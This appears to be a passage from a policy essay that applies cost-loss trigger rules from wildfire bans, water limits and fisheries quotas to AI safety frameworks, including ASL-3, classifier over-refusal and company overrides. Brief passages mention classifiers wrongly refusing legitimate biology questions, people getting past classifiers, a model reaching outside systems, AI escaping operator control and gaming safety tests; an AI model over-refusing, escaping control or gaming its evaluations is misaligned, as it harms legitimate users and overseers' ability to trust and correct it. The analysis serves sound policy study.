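Suppose C is 1, L is 50 and e is 0.5. The trigger is 1/25, or 4%. At a 10% chance of harm, the average total loss is 3.5 with the restriction and 5 without it. At a 1% chance, the figures are 1.25 and 0.5, so it is better not to restrict.

When the chance of harm is just above 4%, the official is right to impose the restriction every time, even though no harm is coming on about 96 of every 100 occasions. At the 4% trigger, 100 restrictions cost 100 and prevent half of four losses of 50, which is also 100. If the restriction works by stopping half of the harmful events, the public record will look even worse, with no harm after 98 of the 100 alarms. Anyone who judges the rule by that record will conclude that the trigger is too low.

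*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the simpler rule p > C/L to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 to protect three sheep worth $200 each, so the boy should call them whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%. On these figures, the villagers rather than the boy made the mistake, because they stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

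A smaller share of alarms is false overall than among those raised right at the trigger, because some readings are far above it. If every probability from 0 to 100% were equally common, 48% of alarms would be false with a 4% trigger. Probabilities for real hazards are mostly low, so the share is usually more than 48%.

The rarer a harm is, the better an indicator must distinguish harmful days from harmless ones. If harm occurs on one day in 10,000, an indicator can justify a restriction at the 4% trigger only if it signals at least 417 times as often on harmful days as on harmless ones, and few indicators do. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows that for very rare events, a warning system lowers average losses only if it issues warnings much less often than the events occur.

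A forecaster who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes should accept more false alarms. In Stephenson's example, each day of a month has a 1-in-30 chance of harm and the cost-loss ratio is 10%. Average losses are lowest when the forecaster accepts false alarms on about 8% of harmless days, which catches just under half of the harmful ones. To limit unusually bad months, the forecaster should raise that rate to 23%, which catches about three-quarters of harmful days.

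### How often fire weather warnings are wrong

The US National Weather Service issues Red Flag Warnings, usually no more than two days ahead, for weather in which fires start easily or spread fast. *Verification of Red Flag Warnings across the Northwestern U.S.* (Clark, Abatzoglou and colleagues, 2020) compared 8,940 warning days between 2006 and 2015 with records of new large fires, meaning the biggest 10% in each forecast zone. About 82% of the warnings were false alarms by this measure. On 71% of the days when a large fire started, no warning was in force.

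The warnings caught 29% of large-fire days, which is low but more than double the roughly 13% that warnings issued at random during the same season would have caught. They caught 46% of the large-fire days for fires started by lightning but only 17% for fires started by people. Forecasters can predict thunderstorms, but their warning criteria don't include the number of people camping. A campfire ban can prevent only fires started by people, so 17% is the relevant figure for such bans. The warnings also caught 42% of large-fire days when the ERC was at or above its 90th percentile and 23% when it was lower, which supports plans like Idaho's that require dry fuel before imposing restrictions.

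The 82% is probably too high. Clark and colleagues counted only new fires, so a day on which an existing fire spread out of control could count as a false alarm. A warning may also lead agencies to restrict campfires and farmers to postpone burning, so that no fire starts. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

The Weather Service scores its fire weather warnings by whether the forecast weather arrived. *Verification Analysis of Red Flag Warnings*, a study of the office in Reno, Nevada, used this method and found that most missed warnings came from borderline conditions. In several of these cases, the wind was strong enough but forecasters expected humidity slightly above the limit, and they issued no warning because they wanted to avoid warning too often. Once vegetation has dried out completely, slightly damper air does little to reduce the fire danger.

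### Do people stop listening?

The evidence that false alarms make people complacent is mixed, and the best of it concerns tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US regions with different false alarm ratios. In regions where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than their other characteristics would predict. A briefing by the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) also concludes that warnings become less effective over time for hazards with many false alarms, but adds that openness from agencies can reduce skepticism.

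About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states, compared their answers with county records, and found no cry-wolf effect. The actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

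Death counts, unlike surveys, don't depend on people's accounts of their own behavior. But regions with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways a statistical model misses, such as housing quality. The effect of false alarms is probably real but modest, and it may not apply to campfire bans, which rangers can enforce with fines.

Roulston and Smith calculate how fatigue from false alarms changes the best trigger, meaning the probability at which officials should issue a warning. If the share of people who comply equals the trigger, and responding costs little compared with the loss, the best trigger rises from near zero to about 58%. The UK's Met Office was then using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. For rare events and a public with little patience for false alarms, however, raising the trigger reduces total costs by less than 5%, so fatigue is a poor reason to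 wait longer before acting on a rare catastrophe. Fatigue also matters less for restrictions that need nobody's cooperation, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests whether or not users take it seriously.

### Whether campfire bans and water limits work

The rule also depends on e, the share of the loss that the restriction prevents, and nobody knows e for campfire bans. *Preventing Human-Caused Wildfire Ignitions on Public Lands* (Edgeley, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 90 publications going back to 1937. Most of the work on fire prevention was done before 1990 and concerned California. The main comparison of campfire policies, from 2005, found that leaving campfires unregulated led to far more damage at campsites, but it found little evidence that bans reduced the number of campfires. Few studies have examined whether forest closures or staged restrictions like Idaho's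 prevent fires.

Edgeley and colleagues report two encouraging findings from related research. One study linked campfire bans to fewer hospital admissions for burns, and another estimated that 10% more police officers per head would reduce accidental wildfires by 3%. Many fires are also preventable, since people cause about 88% of US wildfires and roughly four-fifths of those result from accidents or negligence. But a ban may prevent very little if campers ignore it or if it stops mainly the careful ones. In the earlier example, the trigger rises from 4% to 20% if the restriction prevents a tenth of the loss instead of half. If it prevents only 2% of the loss, the restriction is never worthwhile.

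The effects of water restrictions are much better documented because suppliers meter water use. Kenney, Klein and Clark (2004), in *Use and Effectiveness of Municipal Water Restrictions During Drought in Colorado*, compared eight suppliers' sales in the 2002 drought with the sales expected in such weather. Voluntary limits cut use per person by 4% to 12%, and mandatory limits cut it by 18% to 56%, with the strictest saving the most.

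Mandatory limits also saved more water than voluntary ones in California. In January 2014 the governor asked residents to use 20% less water, and they saved only about 9%. The state then ordered a 25% cut, and savings in the year from June 2015 were about 24%. Part of the increase may have come from a worsening drought and constant news coverage, but the gap in Colorado was just as wide. Planners should therefore rely very little on a voluntary first stage.

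A restriction can also move an activity instead of stopping it. When the lower parts of the San Juan forest went into Stage 1 three weeks before the high country, a camper who wanted a fire could drive uphill. Edgeley and colleagues say this displacement still needs research, including whether it makes other areas more dangerous.

The evidence from fisheries is clearer. From mid-February to the end of April 2001, the European Union closed about a fifth of the North Sea to protect spawning cod. Dinmore, Duplisea and colleagues (2003), in *Impact of a Large-Scale Area Closure on Patterns of Fishing Disturbance*, found that beam trawlers moved to grounds they had rarely fished, where trawling does more damage to seabed animals. The closure may have spared some cod, but it also led to harm to other species.

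If 40% of the activity moves somewhere equally dangerous, a restriction that would have prevented half of the loss prevents only 30% of it, and the trigger in the example rises to 6.7%. AI use can move in the same way. While Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, an attacker could have turned to other models that found the same software flaws. Officials may cite the movement of activity to other countries as a reason to override a trigger.

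### When the restriction itself does harm

Power lines can start wildfires in high winds, so some utilities switch them off when fire danger is extreme. On October 9, 2019, PG&E, which serves much of northern and central California, began a shutoff that affected about 735,000 homes and businesses and roughly 2 million people. Michael Wara, an energy policy researcher at Stanford, estimated that the shutoff could cost the economy about $2.5 billion.

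Some of the harm was physical. About 30,000 of the affected accounts belonged to households that PG&E had registered as needing electricity for medical reasons, such as running breathing machines. California's regulator later found that the company had failed to warn roughly 50,000 customers across three shutoffs that month. During a larger shutoff in late October, 57% of the cell phone sites in Marin County stopped working, which left many people unable to receive an evacuation order by phone.

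The shutoffs also probably prevented fires. After the first one, inspectors found more than 100 places where the wind had damaged lines or thrown branches against them. Not all of these would have started a fire, and few fires become disasters. But in November 2018, PG&E warned customers for two days about a possible shutoff, then didn't carry it out because it judged that conditions fell short of its criteria. On November 8, one of its transmission lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and did about $16.5 billion of damage. PG&E's plan at the time covered lower-voltage lines, so a shutoff would probably have left this one on. Avoiding missed alarms may therefore require restrictions that cover more, as well as a lower threshold for imposing them.

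If a shutoff costs $2.5 billion and prevents 80% of the loss from a fire as expensive as the Camp Fire, it is worthwhile only when the chance of such a fire exceeds about 19%, which is very high for one windy week. PG&E could lower the cost by turning off smaller parts of the network, and it installed switches to do this. The number of customer shutoffs fell from about 2 million in 2019 to 650,000 in 2020 and 80,000 in 2021, although milder weather also helped. If a shutoff cost a tenth as much and gave the same protection, it would be worthwhile when the chance of such a fire exceeded about 1.9%.

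The same reasoning gives each step of a staged rule its own trigger. A stricter step has to justify its additional cost by the additional loss it prevents:

p > (C<sub>2</sub> − C<sub>1</sub>) / ((e<sub>2</sub> − e<sub>1</sub>) · L)

If the first step costs 1 and prevents half of a loss of 50, and the second costs 6 and prevents three-quarters, the first should start when the probability of the loss reaches 4% and the second when it reaches 40%. An agency that compared the second step only with doing nothing would start it at 16%, much too early.

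### Anthropic's activation of ASL-3

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its policy required these stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. In one of Anthropic's trials, people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4.

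This reverses the usual burden of proof. A fire manager who followed the same policy would ban campfires until someone showed that the forest was wet. The policy is reasonable for Opus 4 because the restriction imposed a small burden compared with the possible loss. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had prepared the protections while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't require them. Customers could also still use Opus 4 for nearly everything. The same default would be much harder to defend if Anthropic's only option had been to withhold the model.

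Nobody is likely to learn whether the activation was a false alarm. If no harm occurs, that could mean that the protections worked, that Opus 4 was never dangerous enough to need them, or that nobody seriously tried to misuse it. Releasing an unprotected version to find out would create the risk that the protections are meant to prevent.

### What over-blocking costs

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of the classifiers behind ASL-3 would have refused 44% of ordinary conversations. The improved version refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than an unguarded model, needed about 24% more computing power, and cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a public contest in February 2025, four people still got past it on all eight test questions. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a newer design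 refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed far less extra computing power.

When attackers are rare, most refusals are false alarms, even if the classifier wrongly refuses only a small share of harmless conversations. Suppose 100 of every 10 million conversations come from someone seeking help with a weapon. A classifier that stops 95 of them and wrongly refuses 0.38% of the rest blocks about 38,000 harmless conversations, or 400 for each attacker it stops. If each wrong refusal wastes $5 of someone's time, the refusals cost $190,000, or $2,000 per blocked attacker. The classifier is worth that cost if at least one in 500,000 of the blocked attackers would otherwise have caused $1 billion of damage. The extra computing power needed to run it would add to the cost.

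An average refusal rate can also hide much higher rates for some users. If biology questions make up 1% of traffic and receive all of the wrong refusals, an overall rate of 0.38% means wrongly refusing 38% of biology questions. A vaccine researcher might give up on the model while most users never notice a change. A company that reports only its overall refusal rate therefore leaves out the most useful figure, the rate among people who do legitimate work close to dangerous subjects. Exemptions for vetted users reduce this problem, but they help large laboratories more than a student or an independent security researcher who can't easily prove a good reason for asking.

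### What a missed alarm would look like

A wildfire that starts when no ban is in force is a missed alarm that anyone can see. In AI, the most likely missed alarm is a model that scores below a threshold because the testers prompted it badly, goes on sale with ordinary safeguards, and gives a user the help that makes an attack possible. The first sign might be a cluster of illnesses or a breached network months later, and investigators might never find out that a model was involved. The OpenAI model that got into outside systems in the summer of 2026 was an easier case to recognize because OpenAI was running it at the time.

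Most mistakes of this kind would do no visible harm, so counting disasters would miss them. Companies could instead score their decisions against their own criteria, as the Weather Service does. A developer could retest each model a year after release, using the best prompting and tools then available, and publish how many models it had wrongly placed below a threshold. If it had misplaced three out of 20, it would know, without waiting for anyone to get hurt, that its tests needed a wider safety margin.

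### When the possible loss has no limit

The cost-loss rule breaks down if L is infinite. The trigger C/(e · L) falls to zero, so any chance of harm justifies any restriction that might reduce it, whatever the cost. Some people regard human extinction as an unlimited loss because it would also prevent every future generation from existing. Stephenson avoids the problem by assuming that losses have an upper bound.

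Even if the loss from human extinction is given a finite value, a small risk can justify a very expensive restriction. If a life is worth $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A restriction that cost $1 trillion a year and halved the risk of that loss would be worthwhile at an annual risk above 1 in 40,000. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament on existential risk put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which averages about 1 in 20,000 a year. Even the more skeptical group's median estimate would therefore justify the restriction, provided that it did halve the risk.

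That condition is the weak point, because a restriction can create catastrophic risks of its own. It might let a less careful developer take the lead, or delay a vaccine that AI would have helped to design. If a pause lowers the chance of one catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 and raises the chance of an equally bad one by 2 in 10,000, it is a mistake however large L is. When the losses on both sides are enormous, ordinary losses hardly matter, and the decision depends on whether the restriction lowers the total chance of catastrophe. This is the best reply to the argument for restricting everything, but it doesn't favor deployment, because someone still has to estimate both probabilities.

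Regulators could also ignore risks below some minimum, since nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million by testing a model. British nuclear regulators do something similar with very small risks of death. But a government that ignored a separate 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe in each of 1,000 decisions would accept a total risk of about 1%, so the minimum has to apply to the combined risk of all the decisions.

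For storms and frost, Stephenson looks at losses in bad years instead of average losses. His measure, value-at-risk, is the loss that a user exceeds only in some small share of periods, such as 5%. Switching to this measure wouldn't solve the government's problem either, because a catastrophe with a 1% chance can leave the figure unchanged. A government worried about extinction would do better to set the highest total probability it will tolerate, as Koessler and colleagues propose, and use the cost-loss rule to choose among the restrictions that keep the risk below it.

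## Political override

A government that sets a maximum probability of catastrophe can still refuse to act when an estimate exceeds it. Officials can ignore the trigger, change the rule when the estimate has crossed the limit or is about to, or delay the decision, for example by waiting for another body to act first. Ignored triggers are the easiest of these to count, and some of the longest records of them come from European fisheries.

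### Catch limits above the scientists' advice

Every December, EU fisheries ministers negotiate catch limits for the following year. ICES gives them a recommended figure for most stocks, but they don't have to adopt it. From 2001 to 2015 they set about seven in ten limits above the advice, and the average excess was 20% a year.

That excess adds up over several years. At a fishing rate of 0.3, boats take about 26% of a stock in a year. If they catch 20% more, they take 31% and leave 7% fewer fish in the sea. If they do this five years in a row and the fish breed and grow at the same rate as before, the stock ends up about 30% smaller than it would have been under the advice.

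Ministers sometimes have good reason to depart from the advice, because stock estimates contain errors. But if they had mainly been correcting these errors, they would have set limits below the advice about as often as above it.

A 2013 reform required sustainable fishing rates for all stocks by 2020, and the gap between catch limits and scientific advice narrowed unevenly. Saving Seafood reported that the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, found that limits exceeded the advice by an average of 9% for 2018 and 16% for 2019, when ministers set 55 of 120 limits above it. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Analysis of Fisheries Council agreement on fishing opportunities in the north-east Atlantic* (2019) also found that ministers had reversed some of the previous year's progress.

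Some proposed catch limits already exceed scientific advice before the ministers meet to negotiate them. The European Commission drafts these proposals. Pew's *EU Fisheries Management Still Not in Line With Scientific Advice* reports that 44% of the limits proposed for 2020 were above the advice, and that the Commission often did not fully explain its figures.

For 2025, ministers again set catch limits above scientific advice. They allowed 1,199 tonnes of pollack against advice of 872, and 72 tonnes of cod from the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, against advice of zero (FishSec's *Fisheries Council decision on TAC and quotas for 2025* (2024)). The cod limit is easier to defend than it looks, because it covers only cod that boats catch by accident while fishing for other species, and a limit of zero could have closed those fisheries too.

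### How the mackerel states overfished together

Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic swim through the waters of several countries. From about 2007 more of them spent the summer near Iceland, which began catching them in large numbers and wanted a share of the quota. The governments could often agree on the total catch scientists advised, but not on how to divide it. Each set its own quota, and together these quotas exceeded the total. Since 2010, catches have exceeded the advice by 39% on average, according to World Fishing's *ICES recommends huge quota cuts to Northeast Atlantic mackerel, blue whiting*.

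For 2025, ICES advised a mackerel catch of no more than 576,958 tonnes and expected boats to take 755,143 tonnes (Blue Marine Foundation's *Mackerel fishing should be cut by 70% to prevent stock collapse*). By then the stock had fallen below its critical threshold, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat*. For 2026, ICES advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes, 77% below the expected 2025 catch.

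In November 2025 the EU asked the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in international waters, to adopt that figure. Most members opposed it, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025). The British government told CMSCOMS, a news site, that it had voted no because the coastal states first had to agree on a total in separate talks. Those talks had failed for years to produce a full agreement on shares, so waiting for them meant more overfishing, even if waiting was the correct procedure.

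On December 15, four of the coastal states agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes, 71% above the advice. The UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* gives their shares, which are the basis for the tonnages below. Russia set its own quota, according to SeafoodSource's *North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission continues steps to address Russian mackerel fishing*.

| | Share of 299,010 tonnes | Tonnes |
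|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 30.55% | 91,348 |
| Norway | 26.40% | 78,939 |
| Faroe Islands | 12.00% | 35,881 |
| Iceland | 10.50% | 31,396 |
| Russia | Set separately | 67,548 |
| Total | | 305,111 |
| Advised catch for everyone | | 174,357 |

Together, these five quotas exceed the advised catch by 75% before the EU and Greenland take any fish. In June 2026, the regional commission responded to Russia by limiting Russia's mackerel catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes and forbidding other members' boats to refuel Russian vessels that exceeded the limit.

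This can happen without any government being reckless. If the Faroe Islands give up 1,000 tonnes, they bear the whole loss but get only 12% of any extra fish. They gain only if the cut eventually adds more than 8,300 tonnes to the total catch. Norway, with a larger share, would need about 3,800 tonnes, and a single owner of the whole stock would need just over 1,000. The Colorado River states also failed to agree on how to share a shrinking supply, but the federal government could impose guidelines on them, while no authority can do that to the mackerel states.

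### Why Alaska's pollock quota held

The pollock fishery in the eastern Bering Sea, off Alaska, is one of the largest in the world. When surveys showed the stock shrinking, managers cut companies' total quota by 45%, from about 1.49 million tonnes in 2006 to 815,000 in 2009. The stock then improved, and the quota rose to about 1.25 million tonnes in 2011.

People from the fishing industry sit on the council that recommends the quota and could have asked for more, but US law forbids the council to set a catch limit above the level its scientific committee recommends. The companies also hold fixed shares of the catch under a 1998 law, so none can gain by racing the others. Observers on board record what the boats take. A company with a 10% share today knows it will still have that share when the stock recovers.

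One country controls this fishery, which makes a quota rule easier to follow. But the southern bluefin tuna commission, which has several member governments, has also followed its tested quota rule, and its members too had already agreed on national shares. Settling the shares first seems to matter more than the number of countries.

### A water limit in California and two tourist attractions

In May 2016, California's water board replaced a mandatory 25% cut in urban water use with targets that suppliers set themselves. No fixed drought reading triggered the change. Each supplier had to show how much water it would have after three more dry years, and save enough to cover any shortfall. The mountain snowpack had returned to about 87% of average that spring, but roughly a fifth of the state was still in exceptional drought, the Drought Monitor's worst class. Suppliers had complained that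 the cut was costing them revenue and ignored their investments in storage.

More than four-fifths of the suppliers concluded that they needed to save nothing. Statewide savings fell from 27% in August 2015 to 17.7% a year later. Then one of the wettest winters on record refilled the reservoirs, so nobody found out whether the suppliers' calculations were right. The old rule was crude, since a city with a full reservoir gained little from a 25% cut. But the new rule let suppliers calculate how much restriction they needed, even though they lost money from it.

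Sydney's New Year's Eve fireworks in 2019 were a more defensible case. The danger was high enough for a total fire ban, and more than 280,000 people signed a petition to cancel the display. The city argued that canceling would hurt businesses and visitors, and valued the event at A$130 million. On December 30 the fire service exempted the display from the ban. It was safe because crews set off most of the fireworks over the harbor, and it passed without a serious fire.

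In the spring of 2018, the area around Durango, Colorado, was in exceptional drought and campers faced fire restrictions, but a tourist railroad kept running coal-burning steam engines. A fire that began beside the track on June 1 burned about 54,000 acres. The federal government blamed a cinder from a locomotive, and the railroad later agreed to pay $20 million without admitting fault. Any exemption should depend on whether the activity can cause the harm the restrictions are meant to prevent, however much the local economy relies on that activity.

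### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 24, 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, whatever its competitors did. It then limited the promise to the two situations described earlier, a change it blamed on a combination of three problems.

Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too easy to prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Politics had turned against regulation, so the company's uncertain findings did little to persuade governments. One company might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which describes security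 against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

These problems justify different changes. Ambiguous tests justify finding a better indicator or restricting earlier, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, but not dropping the pause. The impossibility of the strictest safeguards is a better reason to doubt the old promise, because keeping it could have meant stopping indefinitely while others went on. Anthropic could have avoided that by defining the future safeguards so weakly that it was sure to meet them. Outsiders would have found this harder to notice, but Anthropic openly rejected the option.

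When Anthropic eased its AI safety restrictions, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company was no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens when he heard them. A trigger fixed in advance is likewise meant to hold decision-makers to a rule they may later want to break.

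Anthropic says it made the change before reaching the higher levels. But two weeks earlier it had reported that it was getting harder to rule out having reached its AI research threshold, so it rewrote the rule while a reading was close to the entry level. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders believed the company had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such promises from any AI company were worthless.

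The current policy is also easy to change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had issued four more versions by July 8. Some made the policy stricter, and in April the trust gained the power to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports.

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models anyway, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can therefore use its discretion to be more careful than its rules require. But the old promise would no longer have prevented Anthropic from releasing the models.

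### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI wrote its exception into the rule in advance. According to its 2025 framework, a rival's dangerous model released without comparable safeguards raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI may then lower its requirements in that area of capability, under the conditions described earlier, but must share information to show that its safeguards are still better than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

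OpenAI's framework lets the company's leadership decide, without its Safety Advisory Group, whether it has met the conditions, although the board can reverse the decision. Competitors' models can also influence an ordinary release, because the advisory group considers the risk they already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI must announce an adjustment only when it formally lowers a requirement, so it might never announce a more generous reading of "sufficient".

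The framework also called for OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, it paused only some of the work on the model, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. By August 18 it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

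This may not have been an evasion, since OpenAI had not yet confirmed the reading and had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But OpenAI left the hardest part of the rule to be written when it was about to apply to a model, which is when a company has the most to lose from making it strict.

### How far the mackerel comparison goes

Both companies reason partly as a mackerel state does. They expect others to take the risk anyway, so they think holding back would hurt them a great deal and protect the public very little. If every developer follows this reasoning, standards can fall step by step. Suppose safeguards have a strength from 0 to 100, everyone starts at 80, and one careless company releases a model at 30. A rule of staying more protective than that company would let the others drop to 31, and the public would lose most of its protection.

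The companies have a better argument than the fishing states in one respect. Every extra tonne of mackerel caught leaves a tonne less in the sea, no matter how much others have caught. But if a criminal can already get the same help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's safeguards may prevent very little. This holds only if the rival's model is as useful to the criminal and as easy to get.

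The argument fails when the danger comes from the model itself. If two companies each run a model that has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. The second company adds nearly as much risk as the first, just as a second fishing fleet does. OpenAI's clause covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons and hacking, and it would be safer if it left out self-improvement.

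The fishing states at least share an estimate of how much they can catch in total, and they lose their own catch if the stock collapses. AI companies have no agreed figure for how much risk they can take in total, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who don't own them, so they probably have less incentive to restrain themselves.

### Rules against discretion

The best argument for letting people override a trigger is that the measurement behind it may be wrong. In 2018 ICES advised a mackerel catch of about 318,000 tonnes for the following year, a very deep cut, but governments settled on about 653,000. In the spring of 2019 scientists revised their assessment and raised the advice to about 770,000 tonnes. Had governments followed the original advice, the fleets would have lost more than half their permitted catch because of an error. The governments may have been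 lucky, though, since they wanted a larger quota anyway.

Discretion can also produce restrictions that no rule called for. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 had great power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Rozenshtein noted that Amodei had asked for government power to block dangerous models but also for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

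Legislators have not settled who should have the power to shut down AI systems. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), published in October by the legal site Lawfare, warns that proposals for such powers leave it dangerously unclear who may use them, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified. A trigger can specify in advance when a shutdown is justified, but not who should hold the power to order one. A president, a regulator and a court would each face different pressures.

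One argument for automatic action is that a restriction hurts people now, and they can complain, while its benefits come later and are hard to see. A fishing company knows what a smaller quota will cost it this year, but nobody can identify which future crews will benefit. Economists have also long argued that an official who makes the best choice at each moment can do worse than one bound by a rule, because others anticipate those choices. If AI companies expect a regulator to give way whenever safeguards aren't ready, they have less reason to get them ready.

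How good an official's judgment has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a trigger goes off 100 times, and harm is coming in 10 of those cases. Each restriction causes a loss of 1 and, when harm is coming, prevents a loss of 25. Restricting every time the trigger goes off gives a net benefit of 150.

| Official's overrides | Cost of restrictions | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 250 | 150 |
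| 50 false alarms, 1 real danger | 49 | 225 | 176 |
| 50 false alarms, 3 real dangers | 47 | 175 | 128 |

An official who cancels 50 false alarms does better than the rule only if they also cancel at most two of the ten real ones. If the prevented loss were ten times larger, canceling even one real alarm would make the official worse than the rule. Discretion therefore suits campfire bans better than decisions about catastrophic weapons, provided the trigger can detect the danger to some degree.

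### Making override harder

The least burdensome limit on political overrides is to require written reasons. This would have forced the European Commission to explain each catch limit it proposed above the scientific advice, and it lets outsiders check later whether the explanation was right. The reasons should include a prediction, so that an official who lifts water restrictions because the reservoirs will last three years can be questioned if the reservoirs are half empty after one. A government determined to override will usually find reasons, so this requirement works best against carelessness.

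An override with a time limit lapses, and the restriction returns, unless someone renews the override. But renewal can become a habit. US presidents have to renew national emergencies every year, and the one declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than four decades later. A rule could allow one renewal and require a different body to approve any after that.

A second body's consent is useful only if that body doesn't share the first one's incentives. Anthropic needs approval from its board and its trust to rely on the argument most likely to lead to a race, that other companies' systems pose much of the risk anyway. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's advisory group cannot block leadership. But Anthropic's board still answers for the company's commercial success. The scientific committee for Alaskan pollock has a more useful power because it sets a catch limit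 that the council can't vote to exceed.

Rules can also define exceptional circumstances in advance. Scientists for the southern bluefin tuna commission regularly check whether new data fall outside the range their simulations covered. If the data do, the commission can reconsider the quota, because nobody has tested the rule under those conditions. An AI rule could allow an override when, for example, an auditor finds that a model had seen the test answers during training. A rival's release should not count as exceptional, because it is foreseeable and the rule should already specify the response.

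None of these limits helps much against delay, because an official who never decides has nothing to explain or renew. To guard against delay, the restriction has to apply by default until someone decides otherwise. When mackerel talks failed, the EU adopted a temporary quota that ran only from January to June 2026, according to World Fishing. It calculated its share from a total of 156,921 tonnes, 90% of the advised catch. This gave EU fleets a reason to want a quick agreement. But the default didn't bind the four states that went on to agree on 299,010 tonnes, so it protected few fish while the EU gave up much of its catch. At the meeting that set the quota, several EU governments also called for measures against overfishing by non-EU countries, according to the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities* (2025).

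A default also needs someone who can carry it out. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Officials might not know which building the system was running in, and backup generators could keep it running. The researchers add that current proposals focus on who should decide to cut the power and neglect how to do it. The emergency shutdown authority in California's November report would need to solve this problem. For a model on its developer's own computers, the rule could require the developer to stop serving it when a deadline passes, with cutting the electricity as a last resort.

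## Gaming the trigger

An override usually leaves a record, such as a catch limit set above the published advice, but gaming often doesn't. People change the reading, or what they measure, without changing the risk, so the rule appears to be working.

The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in 1975, when he observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. People now usually cite Goodhart's law as the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks. A test score is informative as long as it rises and falls with the ability it measures. Once developers train on the test questions or publish only their best results, the score increasingly reflects those practices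 rather than the ability.

The damage from gaming depends on the errors in the measure. Suppose a company tests many versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score. If real safety and the test's errors vary by similar amounts and both follow a bell curve, a version that scores four points above average is only about two points safer than average. But if the test is usually accurate and occasionally wrong by a huge amount, the best scores come mostly from those errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common such extreme errors are. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, and in the strong form it does harm.

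The most direct way to game a trigger is to distort the reading, for example by landing fish without reporting them. Idaho's fire plan guards against a mild version of this by requiring the "actual, not adjusted" danger class. A company can also influence what its testers measure, for example by having them test a model without the tools that customers will give it. People can also leave the reading accurate and stay just below the trigger level. British fishing boats under 10 meters long faced lighter rules than bigger boats, so owners commissioned "rule-beaters", boats just short of 10 meters with the catching power of much larger ones. Staying just below a level is harmless when the level tracks the danger, as a speed limit does, but length was a poor measure of how many fish a boat could catch.

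### Drought payments and the people who draw the map

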